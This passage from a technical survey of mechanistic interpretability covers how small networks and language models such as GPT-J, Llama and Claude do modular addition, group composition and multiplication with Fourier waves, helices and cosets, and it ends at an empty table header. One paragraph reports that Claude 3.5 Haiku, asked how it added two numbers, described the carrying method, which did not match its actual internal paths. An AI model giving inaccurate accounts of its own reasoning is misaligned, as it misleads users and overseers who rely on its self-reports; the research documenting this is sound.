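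Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice" and that both kinds of transformer run the same algorithm. Their evidence is strong for the inputs to the neurons and weaker for the rest of the claim. When they recalculated the two measures from Zhong's group, the values for the two types of attention overlapped on both. They call the distance between the types small, but the statistical distance in their own table is 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, compared with 1.35 between the two most extreme architectures. For distance irrelevance, the figures are 0.21 and 1.25. The trainable-attention networks also use the Clock to a small extent, since the paper reports that their attention acts as a weak multiplier and gives some neurons waves in a + b.

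All five authors of the approximate-coset paper also worked on this one, so the case for a single algorithm still comes mainly from one group. Later writers use both descriptions. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) calls the 2022 network's mechanism the Clock. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes the Clock and the Pizza as different solutions but cites the work that unifies them.

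### When two descriptions count as the same algorithm

McCracken and colleagues compare their scheme to breadth-first search, which explores a network of points by visiting all the neighbours of a point before moving further away. Two programs can store the points they have yet to visit in different ways and still perform breadth-first search. By analogy, the Clock and the Pizza differ only in implementation.

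The analogy is fair, but it works because programmers agree on which details breadth-first search leaves open. Researchers have no such agreement for neural networks, and they use different criteria. Zhong's group classify a network mainly by its logits, and treat the factor |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| as the defining feature of the Pizza. Yip's group look at how the neurons compute. Their main network doubles angles like a Pizza but has logits closer to a Clock's, so its class depends on the criterion.

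Which description to use depends on what one wants to predict. Approximate cosets are a suitable level of description for judging whether networks trained on the same task converge on similar solutions, and the evidence favours convergence among the architectures tested. Even if Clock and Pizza share much of their machinery, predicting which questions a damaged network will get wrong requires distinguishing them. If only one circle remains, a Pizza fails on pairs almost half a turn apart and a Clock doesn't, and the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem predicts neither result.

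### Which algorithm the mainline model uses

Nanda and colleagues originally wrote that the attention and neuron layers together produce the cosine and sine of the sum. They did not say that attention does all the multiplying, so the finding that neurons receive a disc rather than a circle counts more against the stricter Clock described in later papers than against their account.

By the stricter definition, the mainline model looks like a hybrid. At frequencies 35 and 52, its attention multiplies waves, as in the Clock. At 14, 41 and 42, attention mostly adds the embeddings and the neurons compute the products, as in the Pizza. The heads use the same weights for both positions, so the neurons' inputs at these three frequencies are nearly symmetric in a and b. Zhong and colleagues proved that any symmetric sum of single waves contains the factor cos((x − y)/2), so these inputs should have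 the Pizza's weakness.

The length factor affects the outputs less than expected. If the weighted sums of neurons contained the full factor, a plain wave in a + b would explain 81% of their variance. Nanda and colleagues measured 93% to 97% at these three frequencies, so something must at least partly compensate for the factor.

A doubled frequency could provide this compensation for only one of the three, frequency 41. Twice 41 is 82, and when P = 113 a wave of frequency 82 is the same as one of frequency 31, the unexplained sixth frequency in the embedding. This fits the conjecture that accompanying circles form early and then survive only as a trace. The match could be a coincidence, since five of the 51 other frequencies are twice a key frequency, and one picked at random would match about one time in ten. The embedding contains no doubled wave for 14 or 42, so their compensation must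 come from something else.

The studies by Zhong's and Yip's groups and the geometric comparison all used networks for P = 59, so their measurements don't settle what the mainline model does. Nanda and colleagues published that model's weights, so a simple test would be to keep one frequency of the embedding at a time and check whether the gap between the correct answer and its neighbours collapses for pairs half a turn apart. If the hybrid description is right, the gap should collapse much more at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 than at 35 and 52.

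## The method applied to other operations and architectures

Later researchers took the procedure behind the modular addition analysis and tried it on other operations and other kinds of network. It has five steps:

1. Choose a task with exact rules and few enough inputs to test them all.
2. Find a basis in which the trained weights have only a few large terms.
3. State an algorithm that would produce those terms.
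4. Delete the terms the algorithm uses, then delete everything else, and compare the losses.
5. Measure the same terms in earlier snapshots of the weights to see when they appeared.

The second step is the hardest to carry over, because the ordinary Fourier basis suits addition and another operation may need a different one.

### From clock arithmetic to groups

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, applied all five steps to group composition, a large family of tasks that includes modular addition. A group is a set of elements with a rule that combines any two of them into an element of the set. The rule must be associative, so (ab)c = a(bc). One element, the identity, leaves every element unchanged when combined with it, and each element a has an inverse a⁻¹ that combines with it to give the identity. The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113.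 The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, called S₅, in which ab means "rearrange by b, then by a" and the order matters.

A representation assigns a square matrix ρ(g) to each element g of a group so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for ab, or ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Every finite group has a short list of irreducible representations, which don't split into smaller ones. The character χ(g) is the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(g). If the matrices have d rows, χ(g) is at most d, and it equals d only when ρ(g) is the identity matrix.

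Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them to get ρ(ab), and then compare the product with every candidate answer c:

$$\text{logit}(c)\approx\sum_\rho \alpha_\rho\,\chi_\rho(abc^{-1})$$

If c = ab, then abc⁻¹ is the identity and every character is at its maximum. No other c maximizes every character, as long as at least one of the representations is faithful, meaning that it maps only the identity element to the identity matrix.

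For modular addition, the matrix for n at frequency k is a rotation by the angle w_k n. The inverse of c is −c, so the three rotations combine into one by θ = w_k(a + b − c), and

$$\chi_k(a+b-c)=\operatorname{tr}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}=2\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Apart from the factor 2, this is the formula Nanda and colleagues had found for the logits. Each frequency is one irreducible representation of the group.

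### Rearranging five objects

Chughtai and colleagues' main network learned S₅ with one hidden layer, no attention and separate embeddings for a and b. It used two representations. The sign representation is a single number, +1 if a rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices, and its character is the number of objects that stay in place, minus one. For abc⁻¹, that is the number of objects that c and ab send to the same position, minus one.

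The characters show how the two representations work together. In the table, c differs from the correct answer by the rearrangement in the first column:

| Difference between c and ab | Objects in agreement | Standard | Sign | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (c is correct) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| one swap | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| a cycle of three | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| two separate swaps | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
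| a cycle of four | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| a cycle of five | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| a cycle of three and a swap | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The standard representation alone scores the correct answer 2 above the next-highest answers. Those answers differ from the correct one by a single swap and so have the opposite sign, which is why adding the sign representation with equal weight raises the lead to 3. Waves of different frequencies interfere constructively in the same way.

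In the trained network, the two characters explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The embeddings had rank 17 out of a possible 120, with 16 dimensions for the matrix entries and one for the sign. The ablations also fit the table. Removing the standard character from the logits raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.23, which is worse than guessing, while removing the sign character raised it only to 0.0006.

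Restricted and excluded loss, recalculated with characters instead of waves, showed the same three phases of training. The network learned the sign representation around epoch 250 and the standard representation only around epoch 50,000.

The evidence is weakest for the multiplication step. Entries of ρ(ab) account for only about 11% of the variation in the neurons that handle the standard representation, and most of the rest depends on a or b alone. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the matrices ρ(ab) from the neurons almost exactly by changing basis. This shows that the information is present, but not that the network obtains it by multiplying matrices. They worked out how ReLUs could do the multiplication for one-dimensional representations, but not for higher-dimensional ones.

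### Weak and strong universality

Chughtai and colleagues chose groups to test the universality hypothesis of Olah and colleagues. They distinguished a strong form, in which similarly trained networks learn the same features and circuits, from a weak form, in which networks share underlying principles but each applies them somewhat arbitrarily.

Chughtai and colleagues trained transformers and networks without attention four times each on seven groups. The groups were addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, all rearrangements of five and of six objects, and the even rearrangements of five objects. In every group, a few representations explained at least 93% of the variance in the embedding and output weights. They concluded that all the networks implement the algorithm they had proposed, which supports weak universality.

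Some of their own figures fit this less well. The transformers for addition modulo 118 had an average test loss of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ but an average restricted loss of 0.26. One bad run out of four could produce that restricted loss, but at least one network must have relied on something outside the representations they had identified.

The evidence against strong universality is clearer. Across 50 runs on S₅ that differed only in their random seed, the networks learned different representations and different numbers of them. The sign and standard representations were the most common. The product of these two also has 4 × 4 matrices, like the standard representation, and performs better for weights of the same total size, but the networks learned it less often. Some networks learned 5 × 5 representations, so a preference for small matrices doesn't explain the pattern either. We can therefore analyse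 one network to learn what kind of parts to expect in another, but not to predict which representations it will use.

### The coset objection

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks of the same design on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the rearrangements of six objects, and reached a different conclusion. Their explanation uses subgroups, which are subsets that form groups in their own right. The 24 rearrangements that leave object 5 in place are a subgroup of S₅. Following each of them with one fixed rearrangement gives a coset, for example the 24 rearrangements that send 5 to position 1. (Addition modulo 113 has only trivial subgroups, hence the approximate cosets of McCracken and colleagues.)

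One of their examples is a neuron that tests whether ab sends 5 to 1. Suppose b sends 5 to m′ and a sends m to 1. Then ab sends 5 to 1 exactly when m = m′. The weights for a contribute 6 − 2m and those for b contribute 2m′ − 6, so the neuron receives

$$(6-2m)+(2m'-6)=2(m'-m)$$

which is zero exactly when ab sends 5 to 1. If m′ is larger than m, the ReLU passes the value on. A partner neuron with opposite signs covers the case where m′ is smaller. When either neuron is active, the output weights lower the logits of all answers that send 5 to 1, relative to the rest. With such neurons for all 25 combinations of an object and a position, every wrong answer loses ground somewhere and the correct one never does.

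To find which subgroup each neuron used, Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of S₅ and all 1,455 of S₆ and measured how much the neuron's input varied within each subgroup's cosets. For the vast majority of neurons, the input hardly varied within the cosets of at least one subgroup. In 126 of the 128 networks for S₅, removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged.

Stander and colleagues then reviewed the earlier evidence. A network can produce logits that follow characters without multiplying matrices, because counting the cosets shared by ab and c gives the same pattern. The table above shows this for the standard representation, where the character is the number of agreements minus one and each agreement is one shared coset. The earlier ablations are consistent with both matrix multiplication and coset counting. The team also looked for the matrices in the weights and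 for their multiplication in the neurons, and found neither except for the sign representation.

Their strongest positive evidence comes from looking directly at the neurons' inputs, and their interventions are less decisive. In one intervention, they replaced the ReLU with the absolute value. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the average loss fell from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which they say the matrix algorithm doesn't predict. But He and colleagues found that networks for modular addition need only the |z|/2 part of a ReLU. If that is also true here, the replacement doubles the useful part of every logit, which would roughly square a small loss and bring it to around 10⁻¹², whether or not the neurons use cosets.

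### An account that covers both

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that explains both sets of observations. The matrices of a representation can permute a finite set of vectors. For the standard representation of S₅, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each rearrangement of the five objects rearranges the vectors in the same way. With four objects, the vectors are the corners of a tetrahedron.

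In their account, the network has one neuron, or an equivalent group, for each pair of vectors p and q in the set. Adding up these neurons gives

$$\text{logit}(c)=-\sum_{p,q} p^{T}\rho(a^{-1}cb^{-1})\,q\;\text{ReLU}\big(v\cdot(p-q)\big)$$

where v is one fixed vector for the whole circuit. When c is correct, a⁻¹cb⁻¹ is the identity, so each pair contributes minus p · q times its ReLU value. The product p · q is largest when p = q, but there the ReLU gives zero. The correct answer therefore escapes the largest penalties.

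The neuron that tests whether ab sends 5 to 1 is one of these 25 pairs, and the products of v with the five vectors are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The formula also gives the output weights, which the coset account did not specify. When this neuron is active, it subtracts 0.8 units from the scores of answers that send 5 to 1 and adds 0.2 to the scores of all others.

The account also explains one puzzle about universality. The smallest suitable set for the standard representation has five vectors, so a full circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons. For the standard representation multiplied by the sign, the smallest set has ten vectors, so a full circuit needs 10² = 100. The order of how commonly Chughtai and colleagues found each representation matches the order of set sizes, not matrix sizes.

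### Proving that an explanation is good enough

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning each one into a program that proves a lower bound on a network's accuracy. The program receives the weights and a label for every neuron, and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the correct answer's lead in the idealised network and the most the real logits could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead on an input is larger than the possible difference, the real network must answer that input correctly.

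Wrong labels can only lower the proven accuracy, possibly to zero, because they give an idealised network that is far from the real one.

Trying all 14,400 questions for S₅ gives the exact accuracy in 2.2 seconds, so the purpose of the proofs is to test the explanation. If the explanation captures what the network does, using it should reduce the computation needed. In the formula above, the logits depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so in the idealised network the correct answer has the same lead on every question and the program needs to check only one. The whole calculation took 0.75 seconds on average.

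This program proved that accuracy was at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks. The program that Wu and colleagues built from the coset explanation proved only a lower bound of 0% for every network. They could not build a useful program from the matrix explanation by Chughtai and colleagues, which treated the ReLUs as a black box.

A wrong explanation can correctly predict the result of an ablation, because an ablation measures the effect of one particular change. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this by repeating the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset explanation could not describe, and the results pointed in the same direction. A proof makes this kind of accidental success less likely because it counts anything the explanation omits as the largest error it could cause. It also favors simpler explanations, while an ablation doesn't measure simplicity.

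A failed proof is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be wrong or the program may rest on needlessly pessimistic assumptions. Wu and colleagues accept that such assumptions may partly explain the coset result. Their own account failed on roughly half the networks. They found a cause for many of these failures, such as missing pairs of vectors or a v that varied from neuron to neuron. These gaps would have been easy to overlook without the attempted proofs, since all the neurons still fitted both of the earlier descriptions.

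### Predicting the representation before training

A theorem now explains part of what these studies observed. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* covers networks with one hidden layer of squaring neurons, trained on the complete multiplication table of any finite group. Under a simplified model of training, each neuron almost surely converges to a single irreducible representation. The matrix behind its output weights also becomes proportional to the product of the two matrices behind its input weights. Wu and colleagues describe neurons with this same relation between their weights, although theirs use ReLUs.

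In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) used representation theory to calculate, before training, where the embeddings should end up. For S₅, the theory leaves two equally small candidates, the two representations with 4 × 4 matrices. Each takes up 16 of the embeddings' 120 available dimensions. Unmodified networks took a median of 64,050 steps to generalize. The median fell to 150 steps when Jeong and colleagues confined the embeddings to the right 16 dimensions, but random subspaces of the same size didn't help.

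They also intervened during training, which Nanda and colleagues had not done for modular addition. At step 5,000 of otherwise normal runs, they rotated the embeddings toward the right subspace and continued training, which shortened the delay by a factor of 2.2. The same rotation at step 30,000 shortened it by a factor of only 1.4. These results are good evidence that, for this task, the growth of the useful representation helps determine when the jump happens.

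In the runs without intervention, the networks relied mainly on the sign for much of the delay. At step 10,000, the sign accounted for 96% of the part of the logits that reflected the group's structure, though a network that uses only the sign can't exceed an accuracy of 1/60.

All 20 unmodified runs ended with the same candidate, the one in the coset circuit. This is more uniform than earlier results on universality would suggest. Jeong and colleagues don't know why, though the difference between 25 and 100 neurons is a plausible reason. Starting the embeddings slightly closer to the other candidate was enough to reverse the outcome.

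### Multiplication as addition of logarithms

Modular multiplication looked like a case where the second step fails, because trained networks used all frequencies. Furuta and colleagues, who had reported this, did not try to work out a full algorithm, but one of their experiments hinted at an answer. They froze the attention and neuron layers of a network that had learned addition, and trained a new embedding and output layer around them for multiplication. This network generalized faster than one trained from scratch, and the reverse transfer worked too. Frozen embeddings didn't transfer, so the two tasks seemed to share a computation but encode the numbers differently. (The test is noisy, since frozen layers from a subtraction network could not even be reused for subtraction.)

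The right encoding uses discrete logarithms. For P = 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again, so they run through every number except 0. A number with this property is a primitive root. The discrete logarithm of n is the power of 3 that gives n:

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of n | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Angle at frequency 1 | 0° | 120° | 60° | 240° | 300° | 180° |
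| Cosine of the angle | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Multiplying two numbers modulo 7 adds their logarithms modulo 6. For example, 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. In base 3, the logarithms of 4 and 5 are also 4 and 5. They add up to 9, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 6, and 3 is the logarithm of 6. If each unit of the logarithm is a turn of 60°, the angles for 4 and 5 add up to 240° + 300° = 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the angle for 6. A network that stores these angles can multiply with the algorithm for addition.

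In the ordinary order of the numbers, the bottom row of the table looks irregular, and writing it in ordinary waves takes all three frequencies:

$$\cos\frac{2\pi\log_3 n}{6}\approx0.29\sin\frac{2\pi n}{7}+0.46\sin\frac{4\pi n}{7}+0.75\sin\frac{6\pi n}{7}$$

The matching sine wave compensates for the differences, so the pair has exactly the same size at every ordinary frequency. This holds for every prime, by a classical result on Gauss sums. A network could therefore use a single frequency and still appear to use all the ordinary frequencies equally.

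In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen trained a transformer like the mainline model to multiply the numbers 1 to 112 modulo 113, and compared the two orders:

| Measure | Ordinary order | Order by logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Key frequencies | none | 2, 8, 47, 56 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The logarithms run from 0 to 111, and 112 isn't prime, so some frequencies represent different numbers identically. Only frequency 47 shares no factor with 112 and can distinguish all the numbers by itself. The wave at frequency 56 takes only the values +1 and −1, like the sign of a permutation in S₅.

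The pattern appeared for ten primes and in about 80% of runs with different seeds. This is strong evidence that the network stores logarithms, but the evidence for the rest of the algorithm is weaker because Nguyen reports no ablations in the new basis.

Before Nguyen, Doshi and colleagues (2024) had reordered the weights of trained networks by discrete logarithm and found them periodic, in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*. Nguyen nevertheless writes that earlier researchers had analysed multiplication only in the ordinary basis. Doshi's networks had one hidden layer and no attention, so Nguyen's contribution was to show the same structure in a transformer.

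Doshi and colleagues also conjecture that such networks generalize perfectly on an operation if and only if it can be written as h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)), where each input passes through its own function before a single addition. Multiplication of non-zero numbers has this form, with logarithms as g₁ and g₂, and so does (a + b)². The conjecture fits most of the results of Furuta and colleagues, but they report grokking on a² + ab + b², which doesn't have this form, when networks were trained on at least 80% of the table. Which operations the networks can learn may therefore depend on the amount of training data.

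### Networks that draw the answer

In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) moved the task to a diffusion model, a network that creates an image by removing noise step by step. They represented the numbers 0 to 22 as pictures of the letters A to W. Given two letters, the model had to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23.

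The model grokked with one fixed picture per letter, and it used frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. The usual angle-sum formulas explained 87% to 96% of the variance in the relevant activations. The input to the neurons already contained the products of waves, so attention had multiplied them, as in the stricter version of the Clock.

With 256 handwritten versions of each letter, the model needed an extra layer of neurons before the attention layer to sort the pictures by letter. With that layer, it reached 94% accuracy on unseen pairs. Kim and colleagues also inserted a wrong, partly noisy answer at different points of the 50-step drawing process. The model often corrected it early on, but never from step 20 onward. At about the same point, the activations stopped concentrating on a few frequencies. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a switch from arithmetic to refining the picture. The wrong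 letter is also easier to see in the later, less noisy images, which may partly explain why the model keeps it.

### Networks with two or three weight values

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, Li (2024) restricted most weights of a transformer for P = 113 to −1 and +1, or to −1, 0 and +1. Li hoped that these networks might learn a simpler, discrete method of adding, but their embeddings and logits still contained a few dominant frequencies. They grokked in fewer epochs than the full-precision network, and again only with weight decay.

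The waves were noisier than in the original, especially with two weight values, and single-frequency formulas described the neurons less well. Li kept the embedding and output layers at full precision, having failed to get the network to train otherwise. Those layers could therefore still store accurate sines and cosines. Li could not determine which wave-based algorithm the networks used.

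## Whether the findings carry over to language models

In his August 2022 post, Nanda left open whether large language models also add with waves. He had some reason to think so, because a first look at his network for adding five-digit numbers suggested that it used a variant of the same trigonometric algorithm. He expected waves to be easiest to detect in models that read numbers one digit at a time. GPT-3's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, instead split long numbers into irregular pieces of one to five digits, which made it harder to tell whether a digit stood for tens or thousands.

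Part of ordinary addition is modular, even though sums don't wrap around at 113. The last digit of a sum is its remainder when divided by 10, and the last two digits are its remainder when divided by 100. A wave with a period of 10, meaning that it completes a full turn every 10 numbers, can therefore give the last digit without any information about the others. In the mainline model, frequency 14 has a period of 113/14, or about 8.07.

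### Waves that suit decimal numbers

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found such waves in GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights. After they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on sums of two numbers up to 260, it answered 99.7% of the test questions correctly. When they took the Fourier transform of each late layer's contribution to the logits, periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. The neuron layers also contributed strong waves with much longer periods.

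The fast waves can pick out the last digit, while the slow ones favour answers of roughly the right size. To test this, the researchers removed either kind from the outputs of the attention layers, the neuron layers or both, with the boundary at a period of about 10. The table shows the accuracy that remained:

| Waves removed | From attention | From neuron layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
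| fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model's errors also fit the explanation. Without slow waves in the neuron layers, its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually ended in the right digit. Without fast waves in the attention layers, its answers were off by less than 6.

The number embeddings contained the same fast waves, and so did those of other pretrained models. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on addition alone, no such waves appeared. Accuracy stopped at 94.4%, and many answers were off by one. GPT-2-small reached only 54% when trained from scratch, but 100% when they gave it fixed embeddings from a pretrained model. They concluded that learning from general text is crucial for the wave method.

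*Convergent Evolution* (2026) complicates that conclusion. It reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, the tokenizer determines whether the waves emerge. If each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the representation a network learns depends on the optimizer. Nanda was therefore right that tokenization matters, but much of the evidence comes from models that give every small number its own token, rather than the digit-by-digit models he recommended. A single token lets the embedding act as a lookup table for waves, as it does in the network for P = 113.

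### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without fine-tuning them. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J scored 80.5%, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. The researchers proposed that each model represents a number a by a vector of the form

$$h(a)\approx C\left[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \ \text{for } T=2,5,10,100\right]$$

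where C is a fitted matrix that places these nine quantities in the model's vector space. A point that moves along a line while going round a circle traces a helix, like a spiral staircase. Here, one line is combined with four circles.

They tested the formula in GPT-J by changing the first number in a sum, which changes the answer. They then replaced the vector at that number's position with one calculated for the original number, and measured how far the original answer's logit rose:

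| Replacement vector | Rise in the logit |
|---|---|
| the model's own vector for the original number | 8.34 |
| helix | 7.21 |
| circles without the line | 6.83 |
| nine main directions of variation | 6.13 |
| polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix thus recovers 86% of the real vector's effect, and most of that comes from the circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit anything.

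The helix describes the vectors less completely in other tasks. When GPT-J multiplied a number by 1.5, the helix recovered 5.16 out of 7.86, less than the nine main directions did, so the vectors contain something else that the model uses there. Kantamneni and Tegmark also used some judgement in choosing the periods, picking 100 partly because our number system is decimal.

Storing numbers on a straight line would make ordinary addition simpler than storing them on circles, but the researchers suggest that the line would have to be extremely precise. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors with an R² of 0.997 and added numbers by adding their positions along it. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

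### Errors of exactly ten

The periods also help explain the models' mistakes. In the worked example for P = 113, adding cosines of several frequencies separated the correct answer from its near misses. The same calculation with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and equal weights, gives these scores:

| Answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
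| off by 1 | −1 | 0.309 | 0.809 | 0.998 | 1.12 |
| off by 2 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 0.992 | 1.49 |
| off by 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.809 | 3.81 |
| off by 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

An answer that is off by 10 scores almost as high as the correct one, while an answer that is off by 1 scores far lower. Of the wrong numbers GPT-J gave, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high.

Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute answers that are exactly 10 too low to how the model converts its waves into logits, which have a strong period of 10 and also tend to favour smaller answers. Forgetting to carry a 1 would cause the same error, but then the error should be more common when the last digits of the two numbers add up to 10 or more, and they found no significant difference.

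Zhou and colleagues found that most errors by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 were also multiples of 10. This is only weak evidence of waves in those models, because the researchers couldn't look inside them or rule out mistakes in carrying as the cause.

### How language models form the sum

The mainline model has one layer, while GPT-J has 28. In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into logits. The model needs only about 1% of the neurons to answer 80% of the questions. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves in a, b and a + b, the model kept roughly three quarters of its performance.

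"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" calls this the Clock algorithm, but only part of the algorithm has been demonstrated. The paper shows that the inputs contain waves for a and b and the outputs contain waves for a + b. It suggests that the neurons use the angle-sum formulas to get from one to the other, but could not isolate that calculation. The Pizza algorithm would also produce waves in a + b, so the paper's tests don't distinguish the two. In one respect, GPT-J looks more like the mainline model at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 than like the strict Clock. At those frequencies, the mainline model's attention mostly copies waves and its neurons compute the products.

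This account seems to conflict with that of Zhou and colleagues, who assign most of the modular addition to attention. But they measured how much each layer contributes to the logits, and a layer can contribute a result that an earlier layer computed. In GPT-J, five of the 20 most important heads pass a finished sum from earlier neuron layers to the logits. If GPT-2-XL has similar heads, deleting their fast waves would damage the last digit even though the neurons had computed the sum.

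In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found a similar division between approximate size and last digit. One path used rough values to estimate a sum near 92. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying a 1, which didn't match either path.

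The last-digit path in Claude works like a lookup table, with an entry for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". A table for the last digit has to cover only 100 pairs, compared with 12,769 for P = 113. The same entry contributed when the model predicted the year of a journal volume. Replacing it with the entry for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, as expected. Claude therefore reuses a general method for the last digit, but this experiment doesn't show whether waves underlie the table.

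### An algorithm or a bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models use no single algorithm for arithmetic. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for high performance. Many of these responded to simple patterns, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180, and some directly raised the logits of answers that fit the pattern.

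The researchers call this collection a "bag of heuristics". They sorted 91% of the important neurons into such types, assigning a neuron to a type if its strongest responses overlapped the expected pattern by more than 60%. Deleting all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on questions that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other questions fell less. Deleting neurons from several types that applied to the same question did more damage, because each type provided only part of the support for the answer.

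These findings are compatible with the models using waves. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave of period 2, and one that responds to a broad range of results resembles part of a slow wave. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the models use such features but consider them only part of the mechanism.

The neurons in the mainline model would also look like rules of thumb if studied individually, because the algorithm appears only in their weighted sums. Simple patterns in individual neurons therefore don't rule out an algorithm. To settle the question, researchers would have to check whether the neurons' input and output weights fit together as precisely as they do in the small network. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not establish whether this is true of GPT-J.

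Nikankin and colleagues also cite the models' mistakes as evidence against a genuine algorithm, on the grounds that one should be right every time. But a model that used a correct method with noisy waves would also be wrong sometimes, especially when a wrong answer scores almost as high as the right one.

Their evidence on training gives less support to a comparison with grokking. They examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons formed gradually, and the model seemed to rely on such neurons at every stage rather than switching to them from an earlier method. However, the model was already good at arithmetic by step 23,000, so a sudden change could have happened before then.

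### Six months after August

Questions about months seem closer to the small network's task, because they require addition modulo 12. Engels and colleagues had found that language models arrange cyclic concepts such as weekdays in circles. A model could therefore find the month six months after August by moving halfway round the circle.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B instead finds the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 into February. The model uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

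They located the calculation by swapping small parts of the model's activations between questions. For example, putting the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. Just before the neurons of layer 18, such swaps worked more than 95% of the time. Just after them, swaps of the input month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, while swaps of the answer succeeded almost every time. The circle of months for the answer didn't become visible at the last position until layers 22 to 25.

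The decisive test moved activations from a question about months, whose answer was February, into an ordinary sum. The transferred activations produced 14, whereas they should have favoured February or 2 if the model had already worked out the month. Even when the model named the wrong month for "twenty months after October", the transfer often revealed the correct intermediate sum, 30. Many of its errors therefore arise when it converts a sum into a month.

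The transfers also raised the probability of 114 along with that of 14, and sometimes made 114 the more likely answer. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit in these tasks because the sums are always small. The waves they found had periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All of these divide 100, so 14 and 114 occupy the same point on every circle.

The model therefore performs modular addition on these questions, but not modulo 12. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, published by Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, reports that the model computes several remainders of the sum in parallel. For 6 + 8, these include 0 modulo 2, 4 modulo 5 and 4 modulo 10. Goodfire attributes the shared mechanism to the limited number of weights, which makes a network more likely to reuse one method for related tasks.

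Feucht and colleagues traced the calculation in Llama to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. These fall into separate groups, each of which computes the sum for a wave of a different period. The groups closely resemble the frequency groups in the mainline model. Kantamneni and Tegmark had earlier found weaker evidence for the Clock in Llama than in GPT-J.

The researchers also changed the answer by moving all the waves to the positions for another number, but they had to make the waves ten times as large as usual. Goodfire acknowledges that this leaves the account incomplete, since the model's later layers may normally rely on other information too.

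### How close the match is

| | Network for P = 113 | Language models |
|---|---|---|
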